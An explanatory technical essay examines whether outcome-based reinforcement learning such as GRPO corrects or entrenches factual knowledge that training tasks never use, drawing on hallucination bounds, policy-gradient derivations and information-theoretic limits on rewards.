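# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning correct knowledge that its tasks never use?

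## What does a model learn in pretraining, and why does it get rare facts wrong?

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text. Nearly everything the model can state about the world without consulting a source comes from that text. Many models then go through outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts mathematics problems or programming exercises, a program checks only whether the final result is right, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This second stage has made models much better at mathematics and code, but its effect on their knowledge of facts those tasks never use, including the many they still get wrong after the first stage, is far less clear.

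Careful reasoning lets a model count the letters in a word, but it does not supply a rare fact such as the title of a dissertation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes some simple questions put to chat models in May 2025. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the word has only one. DeepSeek-R1, a sibling model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets the count right. But when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, R1 gave a wrong title and dated it 2005 instead of 2001.

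Much stronger models show the same unevenness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, according to the comparison table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its model of that name. Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall across professional fields. The two percentages are not on the same scale, and the factual test leaves out questions that had become too easy, but the model still fails to give a right answer to about a third of the questions that remain.

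Training a model on task outcomes might correct false facts that the tasks never use, supply missing ones, help the model recall ones it only partly learned, make its guessing worse, or change none of these. To determine which, we first need to understand how the errors arose.

### Two stages of training

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text. The training program then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The model's penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the text names Florence as Dante's birthplace, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave "Florence" a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. To keep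 this penalty low over a very large corpus, the model must absorb much of what the text reports. The result is the base model, and its parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights without looking anything up.

That penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. People often post sentences like this, so a good predictor has to give them, as a class, a fair amount of probability. Any predictor can also generate text if each next token is picked at random in proportion to its probability. Nearly all the lunch reports a model generates this way will be false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact, and on this account some hallucination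 follows from predicting text well.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant recipe after pretraining as fine-tuning on example solutions followed by reinforcement learning. In a simplified round of reinforcement learning, the training program gives the model a task, such as a competition problem with the answer 113. The model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, which differ because it samples its tokens at random. A checker gives each rollout a score of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. This score is called a verifiable reward because a program or an answer key can assign it. The training program then changes the weights to make rollouts that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. If three of eight rollouts reached 113, the update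 pushes up the probability of everything in those three, including both sound steps and irrelevant remarks.

During pretraining, the model learns to imitate the next word in the corpus, whether that word is right or wrong. Reinforcement learning provides no text to imitate, so the model trains only on words it generates itself.

### A floor under the errors of a base model

Pretraining leaves many errors about long-tail facts, meaning facts that appear rarely in the training text. Some of these errors come from the training text itself, because large corpora contain plenty of mistakes and base models repeat them. But Kalai and Vempala showed that errors would remain even if every sentence in the corpus were true.

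Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers gets it right without having seen that pair. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates the framework and notes that no underlying rule determines that *The Shining* came out in 1977. A model has to learn that date from the text.

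If the corpus never mentions a person's birthday, all 365 dates are equally plausible to a model trained on it, and 364 of them are wrong. If birthday questions in the corpus are usually answered with a date, a model that imitates the corpus will usually give a date too, and for this person it will almost always be wrong. The model's error rate on birthday questions is then at least about the share of those questions that concern people whose birthdays the corpus never mentions.

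That share can't be counted directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it from the facts that appear only once. Suppose we collect N birthday statements and pick one at random. The chance that none of the other N − 1 statements concerns the same person is exactly the fraction of statements about people who appear once. The next statement we collect would be compared with N others instead of N − 1, so the same fraction approximates the chance that it concerns someone new. The facts seen once are used only for this estimate, and the unavoidable errors fall on facts the model never saw.

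Kalai and Vempala's first version had no questions in it and no way to decline. Kalai and colleagues added both. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. Then, with probability at least 99%, the error rate of any model trained on those examples satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

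where E is the smallest number of wrong answers open to any question (364 for birthdays) and δ measures miscalibration. Calibration is a notion from weather forecasting: a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Here δ compares the total probability that the model gives to its more confident answers with the probability that the same answers have in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, for a simple reason. If scaling all the confident answers up or down would bring them closer to the text, doing so would also lower the training penalty, and training would already have moved the weights in that direction.

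Suppose a corpus holds 100 million birthday statements, 20 million about people who appear once and 80 million about a million better-known people, so the singleton rate is 20%. The 2/E term subtracts about half a percentage point and the logarithmic term about one and a half, which leaves a floor of 18%, less δ, on the error rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this floor. Their method keeps the error rate here below about 20.1%. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the floor would drop to under 8%, so the bound is strong only for large collections.

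The paper formally defines the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, although its informal summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. In the invented corpus, 20 million of the 21 million people, or 95%, appear once, yet the singleton rate is 20%. The error rate likewise weights questions by how often they come up in the corpus. A quiz that gave each person an equal chance of being picked would include far more obscure people, and the model would do much worse on it.

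The theorem makes strong assumptions about the training data: all statements are true and independent of one another, and each fact has one written form. It also assumes that each question has a single correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from the candidates and independently of every other question, and that test questions follow the same distribution as training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect that dropping several of these assumptions would raise the error rate, since real corpora contain falsehoods and real facts come in many phrasings. Dropping the assumption that answers are random and independent would probably lower it for some facts. A surname and a nationality carry some information about a birthplace, so a model can guess better than chance where people it has no record of were born, but it can hardly do so for their birthdays.

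A model can also avoid the error floor by being miscalibrated, which raises δ. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never err, but it would be badly miscalibrated because the corpus does answer many of those questions, and the floor would vanish. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately introduced a milder miscalibration to concentrate probability on well-learned facts, and hallucination fell. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which later restated the theorem, describes the follow-up experiments as largely corroborating the relationship.

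This exception matters for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that its calibration was clearly worse after reinforcement learning. So the floor applies to base models, but later training could take a model below it without adding any facts, by getting it to decline more often.

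### Facts that appear more than once

The bound does not cover facts that the corpus repeats. Kalai and Vempala noted that a published article usually appears on several pages, so there is no statistical reason why a model must invent article titles. They suggested limited capacity as one possible reason why models do it anyway. Measurements of recall show that a few appearances are often not enough for a model to recall a fact.

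The classic study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55% as the count went from 10 documents to 10,000. The count was rough, since only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough to answer the question. Human annotators given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not simply harder. The researchers also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell markedly on questions that originally had many such documents, which suggests that training on them causes the model to recall the answer.

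Newer work confirms the pattern. *NanoKnow* (2026), using nanochat, a model with open training data, found that accuracy was more than twice as high for answers with more than 50 supporting documents as for answers with 1 to 5. For *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked almost 9,000 of the references automatically. Across 16 models from four families, parameter count and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. This fits the guess about capacity, but the models were told to give ten references and no comment, so a model that could produce only four real ones had no good way to stop there.

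*LMEnt* (2025) tracked the facts that a model gained and lost between pretraining checkpoints. It concluded that a fact's frequency alone does not determine whether the model gains or loses it, and that other factors, such as when the fact appears in training, may confound the relationship.

### Four ways to get a fact wrong

A model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons, and the effect of later training depends on the reason. Four kinds of failure therefore need separate names.

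The simplest reason a model gets a rare fact wrong is that its weights don't store it. A birthday that appeared only in a local obituary will be missing if the obituary wasn't in the training corpus. A small model may also lack room for a fact that was. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a fact is stored by giving the model a Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and having it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either version are right. Across 2,150 facts, storage failures fell from 85% for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with one billion parameters, to 23% for the largest, with 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Models would surely store a smaller share of facts from parish newsletters,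 since developers are likely to prioritise Wikipedia when they assemble training text.

A latent fact is one that the model's weights hold but the model seldom outputs when asked. Calderon and colleagues give the example of Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Even the strongest models they tested failed to directly recall a quarter to a third of the facts.

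At least for large recent models and encyclopedic facts, low accuracy on rare facts may come more from failing to recall them than from never having stored them. The share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro had stored was only five points lower for the least visited Wikipedia pages than for the most visited (94.5% against 99.5%), but its direct recall of the stored facts was 21 points lower (63.3% against 84.6%). Reasoning before answering recovers some of the facts that a model has stored but fails to recall directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that it produced answers that were effectively out of reach without it, partly because recalling related facts first makes the right one easier to produce.

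An error can also be entrenched, meaning that the wrong answer is so dominant that the right one almost never comes up, however often one asks. Suppose a minor chemist was born in Lund but spent a career in Stockholm, and an early biographical dictionary gives Stockholm as the birthplace. If most later pages copied the dictionary, a base model that learned its text faithfully will answer Stockholm nearly every time. A correct page or two may have left some trace in the weights, but the model's samples will rarely show it.

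There is no sharp line between latent facts and entrenched errors, but repeated sampling can roughly place a fact between them. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) drew 128 random answers per question from instruction-tuned models (models that had already had some training after the base stage) and counted how many were right. A fact that appears in 12 of the 128 samples is latent but fairly accessible. If it appears in none, the model may lack the fact, or the right answer may still have a probability of up to about 2%, which a sample of this size could miss by chance. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the count as a measure of how readily the model produces an answer, not as proof that a fact is stored or absent. They also found that a majority vote over 32 answers helps only marginally, because the vote picks the right answer only when it is already the most common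 one.

The last failure is guessing when the model could have abstained, either by refusing to answer or by saying it didn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to give a date only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Such scattered answers suggest that no single date had much support in the weights.

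A model that doesn't know a fact can either guess or decline to answer, so one wrong answer can reflect both a missing fact and a needless guess. Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately with a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. A model that gets 60 questions of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 25%. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Ordinary grading encourages guessing because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, a blank answer always scores zero, while a wild guess may be right.

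### Exercised and idle knowledge

Which of these failures a reward can correct depends on which facts the training tasks exercise. A task exercises a fact if the fact appears in rollouts and the reward depends on it. For example, a number theory problem may require Fermat's little theorem, and a rollout that misstates the theorem will usually end in a wrong answer. Coding tasks exercise the names of library functions in the same way, because a program that calls a nonexistent function fails its tests.

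Idle knowledge is knowledge that no training reward depends on. The title of Kalai's dissertation is idle in ordinary training on mathematics and code. Many facts that appear in rollouts are idle too. The model may mention in one attempt at the number theory problem that Fermat was a lawyer and in another that he was a monk, but neither remark affects the score. A word problem about a train from Leeds to York states the distance, so the reward doesn't depend on what distance the model would have given from memory.

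Whether knowledge is exercised therefore depends on the training tasks and not on the subject. A training set that includes medical examination questions with an answer key exercises a good deal of medical knowledge. This distinction leaves open what happens to recall as a skill. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) argues that reasoning one's way to a stored fact differs in kind from the reasoning involved in common training on verifiable rewards. In its tests, four reasoning models did not do their best reasoning on trivia questions by default and needed an explicit cue to think step by step, which mathematics and coding problems do not require. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded correct answers to factual questions directly and removed from the test set every fact that the training questions had covered, so their training exercised the skill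 of recall but not the tested facts.

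## Can a reward change a belief that the task does not use?

Suppose a model has written "Fermat was a" and gives "monk" a probability of 75% and "lawyer", the correct word, 25%. The model has a false belief in the limited sense that it gives a wrong answer the higher probability. During reinforcement learning on number theory, it may write about Fermat thousands of times. Whether and how the two probabilities change depends on how the training program turns rewards into weight changes.

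### From a reward to a change in the weights

The training program tries to raise the average reward. Call the weights θ and the average reward J(θ). The program estimates the gradient ∇J(θ), which is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest, and moves the weights a short way along it. Researchers call the formula for this direction the policy gradient, "policy" being their word for a model that chooses actions, which here are tokens. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give it in essentially this form:

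∇J(θ) = E[ R(y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ) ]

Here y is a rollout and R(y) is its reward. The token at position t is yₜ, and hₜ is the problem plus the rollout before that token. The model gives the token probability π(yₜ | hₜ). The term ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ), known as the score function, is the direction to move the weights to raise the logarithm of that probability. Σₜ adds these directions over all the tokens in the rollout, and E averages over training problems and the rollouts the model samples for them. With a reward of 1 or 0, the update makes the tokens of successful rollouts more likely in their contexts, and failed rollouts contribute nothing.

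Most of the open experiments use a refinement called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each rollout against the others on the same problem: in a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards. For right-or-wrong rewards, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, reduce this to √(wrong/right) for every right rollout and −√(right/wrong) for every wrong one, with "right" and "wrong" standing for the number of each in the group. If three of eight rollouts are right, each of the three has an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the other five about −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they do in any group.

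GRPO then uses the advantage in place of the raw reward, so that one problem contributes

(1/G) · Σᵢ (Aᵢ / Lᵢ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

to the update. The subscript i marks the rollout, and Lᵢ is its length in tokens. GRPO also includes two safeguards. A clip stops pushing a token once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, since the model wrote the rollout. A penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning.

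*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the policy gradient and proves that, when the only reward comes at the end, every token of a rollout has the same advantage, so the advantage Aᵢ has no subscript t.

### Three conditions for a direct correction

A small model of a single fact shows what a reward needs in order to correct it. Suppose the fact comes up in a share m of the rollouts on some problem. When it does, the model states the right version with probability q and a wrong one otherwise. Rollouts with the right version succeed with probability p₁ and rollouts with the wrong version with probability p₀. The average reward is then

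J = m · [ q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀ ] + a part that does not involve q

Let z be the log-odds of the right version, log(q/(1 − q)), which is the quantity that the weights control most directly. When z rises a little, q rises at the rate q(1 − q). The slope of the average reward is therefore

dJ/dz = m · q(1 − q) · (p₁ − p₀)

If any of the three factors is zero, the reward puts no direct pressure on the belief. So the fact has to come up in rollouts (m above zero), the reward has to depend on it (p₁ above p₀), and the model has to sample the correct version at least occasionally (q above zero). The pressure is also zero when q is 1, but then the belief needs no correction. If p₁ is below p₀, for instance because the answer key is wrong, the reward pushes the model toward the falsehood.

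The slope is also small when the model rarely states the right version of a fact. Suppose a fact comes up in half the rollouts, and the right version raises the chance of success from 20% to 80%. If the model states the right version 10% of the time, the slope is 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.6, or 0.027. If it does so 0.1% of the time, the slope is about 0.0003, ninety times smaller.

For most long-tail facts, m is zero. No rollout on a geometry problem mentions the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The policy gradient adds up terms only for tokens the model wrote, so it has no term for that title. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show the same thing in a simulation where a policy chooses among 16 possible answers to each of 512 problems. They attached a trait to some answers but never rewarded it. A trait that no answer displayed could neither spread nor shrink,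 however closely the simulation's design tied it to success.

The reward usually depends on a fact only to some degree, because a model can also reach the right answer by luck. In a four-way multiple-choice question, a random pick is right a quarter of the time, so p₀ is well above zero. Wang and colleagues examined about 7,400 problems from MATH, a standard training set of competition mathematics, and found that 56% have answers from a set small enough for guessing to matter. About a quarter of the problems have a whole-number answer between −10 and 10, which a random guess from that range gets right one time in 21. A rollout that reaches the right number gets the same reward even if it misstates a theorem along the way.

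### Answers that the model never tries

The birthplace of Section 1's invented chemist is an example of an entrenched error, since most sources say Stockholm but the chemist was born in Lund. Suppose the training set does ask for the birthplace and rewards "Lund", so that every rollout involves the fact and the reward depends on nothing else. If each rollout has probability q of saying Lund, the chance that at least one in a group of eight does is 1 − (1 − q)⁸. That is about 57% if q is 0.1, but 0.8% if q is 0.001.

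| Probability of the right answer | At least one right in 8 | At least one right in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

In all the other groups, every rollout gives a wrong answer and every reward is 0. Each reward then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. Even eight wrong answers do not count against "Stockholm", because GRPO penalises a rollout only for scoring below its group's average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that, in general, a group provides a training signal only if it contains both successes and failures.

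Larger groups are more likely to include a rare answer, as the table shows. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, but smaller groups are common. Morris and colleagues drew eight per problem in their harder mathematics runs and went through the problems three times, for a total of 24 attempts at each. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has about a 2.4% chance of appearing in 24 attempts, if training leaves that probability unchanged.

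Developers know these dead groups well because the groups waste computation. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question on which all eight rollouts fail, while an easy question gets more rollouts than it needs. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong rollout. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems with no right rollouts correlated at −0.86 with relative performance across the checkpoints of two training runs, though a weaker model would have more such problems in any case.

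In mathematics, a model that cannot solve hard problems can train on easier ones until it occasionally solves a hard one, and the reward signal then returns. A question about a birthplace has no obvious easier version. Practice on other chemists might improve the model's recall in general, but no sequence of simpler questions would let it infer that a particular chemist was born in Lund.

If the model does answer "Lund" in a rollout, the update is large. A single success among eight rollouts has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. Wang and colleagues consider such large weights a hazard because GRPO gives lucky guesses the same weight as sound reasoning. When they replaced the magnitude with one that ignores how rare success was, a small instruction-tuned model averaged 36.6% over eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2%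 under ordinary GRPO. The hazard is smaller for a bare factual question, because a lucky "Lund" is still true and it is desirable to make that answer more likely.

An error can also persist in a group with mixed results. Suppose all eight rollouts open with the same false sentence and three of them succeed for unrelated reasons. If we ignore the division by length, each rollout's update to that sentence is proportional to its advantage. The advantages sum to zero, so the successes raise the sentence's probability as much as the failures lower it.

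### A false remark in a correct solution

Fermat's profession comes up in rollouts, and the model sometimes writes "lawyer", but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. For example, a successful rollout for the problem "What is the remainder when 2¹⁰⁷ is divided by 101?" might run as follows.

> Fermat was a monk who found that if p is a prime that does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Here p is 101, so 2¹⁰⁰ leaves remainder 1. Since 2¹⁰⁷ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁷, 2¹⁰⁷ leaves the same remainder as 2⁷ = 128, so the remainder is 27.

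The answer and the theorem are right, but the profession is wrong. If a rollout mistakenly used p as the exponent in the theorem, it would treat 2¹⁰¹ as leaving remainder 1 and get 2⁶, or 64, which the checker would mark wrong. Correcting "monk" to "lawyer" would not change the answer of 27.

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts, all of which begin "Fermat was a". Six continue with "monk" and two with "lawyer", and three of the eight reach 27. The rollout above has an advantage of +1.29, which multiplies the term for "monk" as well as the terms for the theorem. On its own, this rollout's update makes the model more likely to call Fermat a monk. *GRAIL* (2026) describes the same problem in reasoning, where a flawed step that happens to precede a right answer gets the same update as the inferences that produced the answer.

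The other seven rollouts also affect the update. Because the advantages sum to zero, the group's net push on the log-odds of "monk" is proportional to the sum of the advantages of the six rollouts that contain the word. That sum depends on which two of the eight rollouts contain "lawyer" instead. If the profession has no bearing on success, all 28 possible pairs are equally likely.

| Where the two "lawyer" rollouts fall | Ways | Net push on "monk" |
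|---|---|---|
| Both among the five wrong | 10 | +1.55 |
| One right, one wrong | 15 | −0.52 |
| Both among the three right | 3 | −2.58 |

The pushes on the belief average exactly zero when each is weighted by the number of ways it can occur. Any single group still moves the belief, but in a random direction.

The result does not depend on these numbers. Let h be the context "Fermat was a" with all that precedes it, and let a stand for any token that could come next. Since the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself,

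Σₐ π(a | h) · ∇ log π(a | h) = Σₐ ∇π(a | h) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | h) = ∇1 = 0

The score function, which is the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability, averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are. This is called the score-function identity. If the rollout's advantage is independent of which token the model picked at this point, the expected update from that token is the average advantage multiplied by the average score, which is zero. In the example, the model writes "monk" with probability 0.75 and "lawyer" with probability 0.25. The score with respect to the log-odds of "monk" is 0.25 for "monk" and −0.75 for "lawyer", so the average is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

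Over many groups, the pushes on a fact the task does not use mostly cancel, while those on a fact it does use accumulate. Morris and colleagues describe resampling this way, as a process that separates what affects the reward from what does not. A hundred groups like the one above would typically leave a net push on "monk" of about 13 in either direction, compared with 155 if every group pushed as in the table's first row. The pushes on a rare fact have little chance to cancel, but there are few of them, because the fact may come up only once or twice in a training run.

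The identity holds only if the reward is independent of the remark, and a remark can affect the reward without being relevant to the problem, because the model's earlier words influence what it writes next. If "monk" tends to set off a digression about monasteries, and the rollout reaches its token limit before giving an answer, then "monk" lowers the expected reward and training will discourage it. GRPO's division by length has a weaker effect of the same kind, since it changes the credit per token whenever one version of a remark makes rollouts longer. Both effects come from length rather than falsity, so a true digression of the same length would be affected equally.

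A remark can also spread because of what comes before it. Suppose the model recalls the theorem more reliably, and also says more about Fermat's life, when it writes like a textbook. Rewards then favour the textbook style, and remarks about professions become more frequent too, even though the expected push on the word "monk" itself is zero. Soubki and colleagues call this effect trait hitchhiking. They show that the change in how common a trait is in the model's output equals the covariance between having the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies an output's probability. Biologists know this formula as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. The researchers point out that it is an accounting identity and does not predict where training will go.

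In their experiment, a small instruction-tuned model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a supposed other person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than a random pick among four options, wrong hints had almost no influence at the end. In a separate run on grade-school mathematics, five internal features initially uncorrelated with reward stayed close to their starting levels over 20 updates, apart from some temporary changes. Neither experiment tracked a factual belief, but both fit the derivation, in which an unrewarded property changes when it is correlated with success and otherwise stays roughly the same.

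### When the average push is zero and the model changes anyway

When a model is trained on number theory, its rewards are effectively random with respect to its belief about Fermat's profession. Models can still change when rewards are random for the whole task. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports that GRPO with randomly assigned rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often did not improve models from other families.

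Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clip. With a limit of 20%, the clip lets a token's probability rise from 75% to 90% in one round, but only from 1% to 1.2%, so it favours whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason in program code without running it, and under uninformative rewards the frequency of this habit rose from 65% to over 90%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained the same model on random rewards with and without the clip, and accuracy often rose without it and sometimes fell with it. The clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They argue that the clip mainly makes the output less varied, and that the benefit of random rewards depends on how often the model is right before training. They also prove that the expected variety of the output changes even without a clip, through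 terms proportional to the square of the step size, which the zero-average argument omits. In their idealised case of a choice between two options, variety tends to shrink if the favoured option has a probability below about 82%, and to grow above that.

In the example, a model that gives "monk" a 75% probability would tend to become more certain about Fermat's profession, for reasons unrelated to what his profession actually was. If Shao and colleagues are right about the clip, the model would tend to settle on "monk" because it already prefers that answer. Both studies measured mathematics scores and habits of style, so applying their results to facts is an inference. But neither mechanism favours an answer because it is true, and one of them could entrench an error that the task does not use.

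The penalty for drifting from the reference model discourages such movement by keeping the probabilities of the model's word choices in its rollouts near their old values, whether what the model says is true or false. Some recipes, including the one in *Reasoning Curriculum*, omit this penalty.

### Shared weights

So far the argument has treated the probability of "monk" as if it could be adjusted independently. This was true in the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, where the policy was a table with separate entries for each problem, and an update on one problem left all the others unchanged. In a neural network, however, the same weights produce every probability in every context, so a step that makes "27" more likely after a calculation can also change the title that the model gives for Kalai's dissertation.

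For a small step, a simple formula gives the size of this side effect. Suppose training pushes token a in context h with advantage A and step size η. For any other token b in any other context k,

change in log π(b | k) ≈ η · A · ⟨∇ log π(b | k), ∇ log π(a | h)⟩

The angle brackets denote the dot product of the two gradients, which measures how far they point the same way. A training step that raises a also raises b if the dot product is positive, lowers b if it is negative, and leaves b unchanged if it is zero. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) works out the full version for reinforcement learning, where the empirical neural tangent kernel measures the similarity between contexts. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the influence is mutual for a single step, so if training on a sum would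 shift the model's belief about a birthplace, training on the birthplace would shift its answer to the sum.

Gradients would be at exact right angles only by coincidence. In two small models, Tomihari measured how similar the internal vectors used to compute next-token probabilities are across unrelated inputs. The average similarity was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. As a result, part of every update raises the rewarded token's probability in all contexts, which makes the model more confident whatever the question. These vectors account for only one component of the kernel, and the other can be far more selective.

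The derivation rules out a direct correction of facts that the task does not use, but an indirect one remains possible. The sign of the dot product has no built-in connection to the truth of b. For a missing fact, such as a birthday, a side effect could produce the right date only by luck. A side effect is more likely to help with a latent fact, because a general improvement in how the model searches its memory might bring it out. Yang and colleagues measured gains on facts that their training questions had not covered, but they rewarded the model for recalling facts. Only experiments can show whether training on mathematics and code has any such effect, and whether it outweighs the damage.

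The damage is easiest to see in supervised training, where a model learns to reproduce given answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. They then tested it on other facts it had known before training, none of which appeared in the training set. Accuracy on these reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy on the untrained ones held steady and ended at about 96%.

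The model forgot more when the invented names resembled real ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random strings of characters for names, it forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. This fits the dot-product formula, because similar names produce similar internal vectors, and an update on one also affects the other.

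Reinforcement learning on mathematics trains the model on its own text, which contains few facts that are new to it, so the run with only known facts is probably the closer comparison. That would suggest little harm to knowledge that the task does not use. The run does not show whether training corrects mistaken beliefs, because the test covered only facts that the model already had right.

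## How much information can rewards carry into the weights?

Reinforcement learning could change any fact a model holds as a side effect of updating shared weights, but information theory limits how much of that change can reflect what is true. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss, even when the rollout runs to thousands of tokens. In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from every token of the text.

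### At most one bit per rollout

The average information in a right-or-wrong reward depends on the probability p that the rollout succeeds:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result carries an average of one bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits if it succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.011 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The last figure is so low because a failure that was almost certain in advance provides almost no information.

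John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, turn this into a limit on the weight update. Each rollout's share of the update is a direction multiplied by the rollout's advantage. The direction depends only on the current model and the tokens it happened to sample. Only the advantage depends on which answers the checker accepts. Let G be the update, S the direction, A the advantage and R the unknown rule by which the checker gives rewards. Then, given everything that has happened in training so far,

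I(G; R) ≤ I(S, A; R) = I(A; R | S) ≤ H(A)

where I(G; R) is the number of bits that G reveals about R. The first step holds because multiplying S by A can't create information about R that the two did not already contain. The second holds because S reveals nothing about R by itself. H(A) is the information in the advantage, and it does not grow with the number of weights. GRPO computes the eight advantages of a group from eight rewards, so a group supplies at most eight bits, and none if every rollout fails.

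The weights can still move a long way for other reasons, such as random updates that shift the model's belief about Fermat's profession, but this movement carries no information about the right answer. Facts might also enter through the wording of the training problems, but GRPO does not train the model to predict that wording. If every rollout copies a fact from the problem, the updates from those copies roughly cancel.

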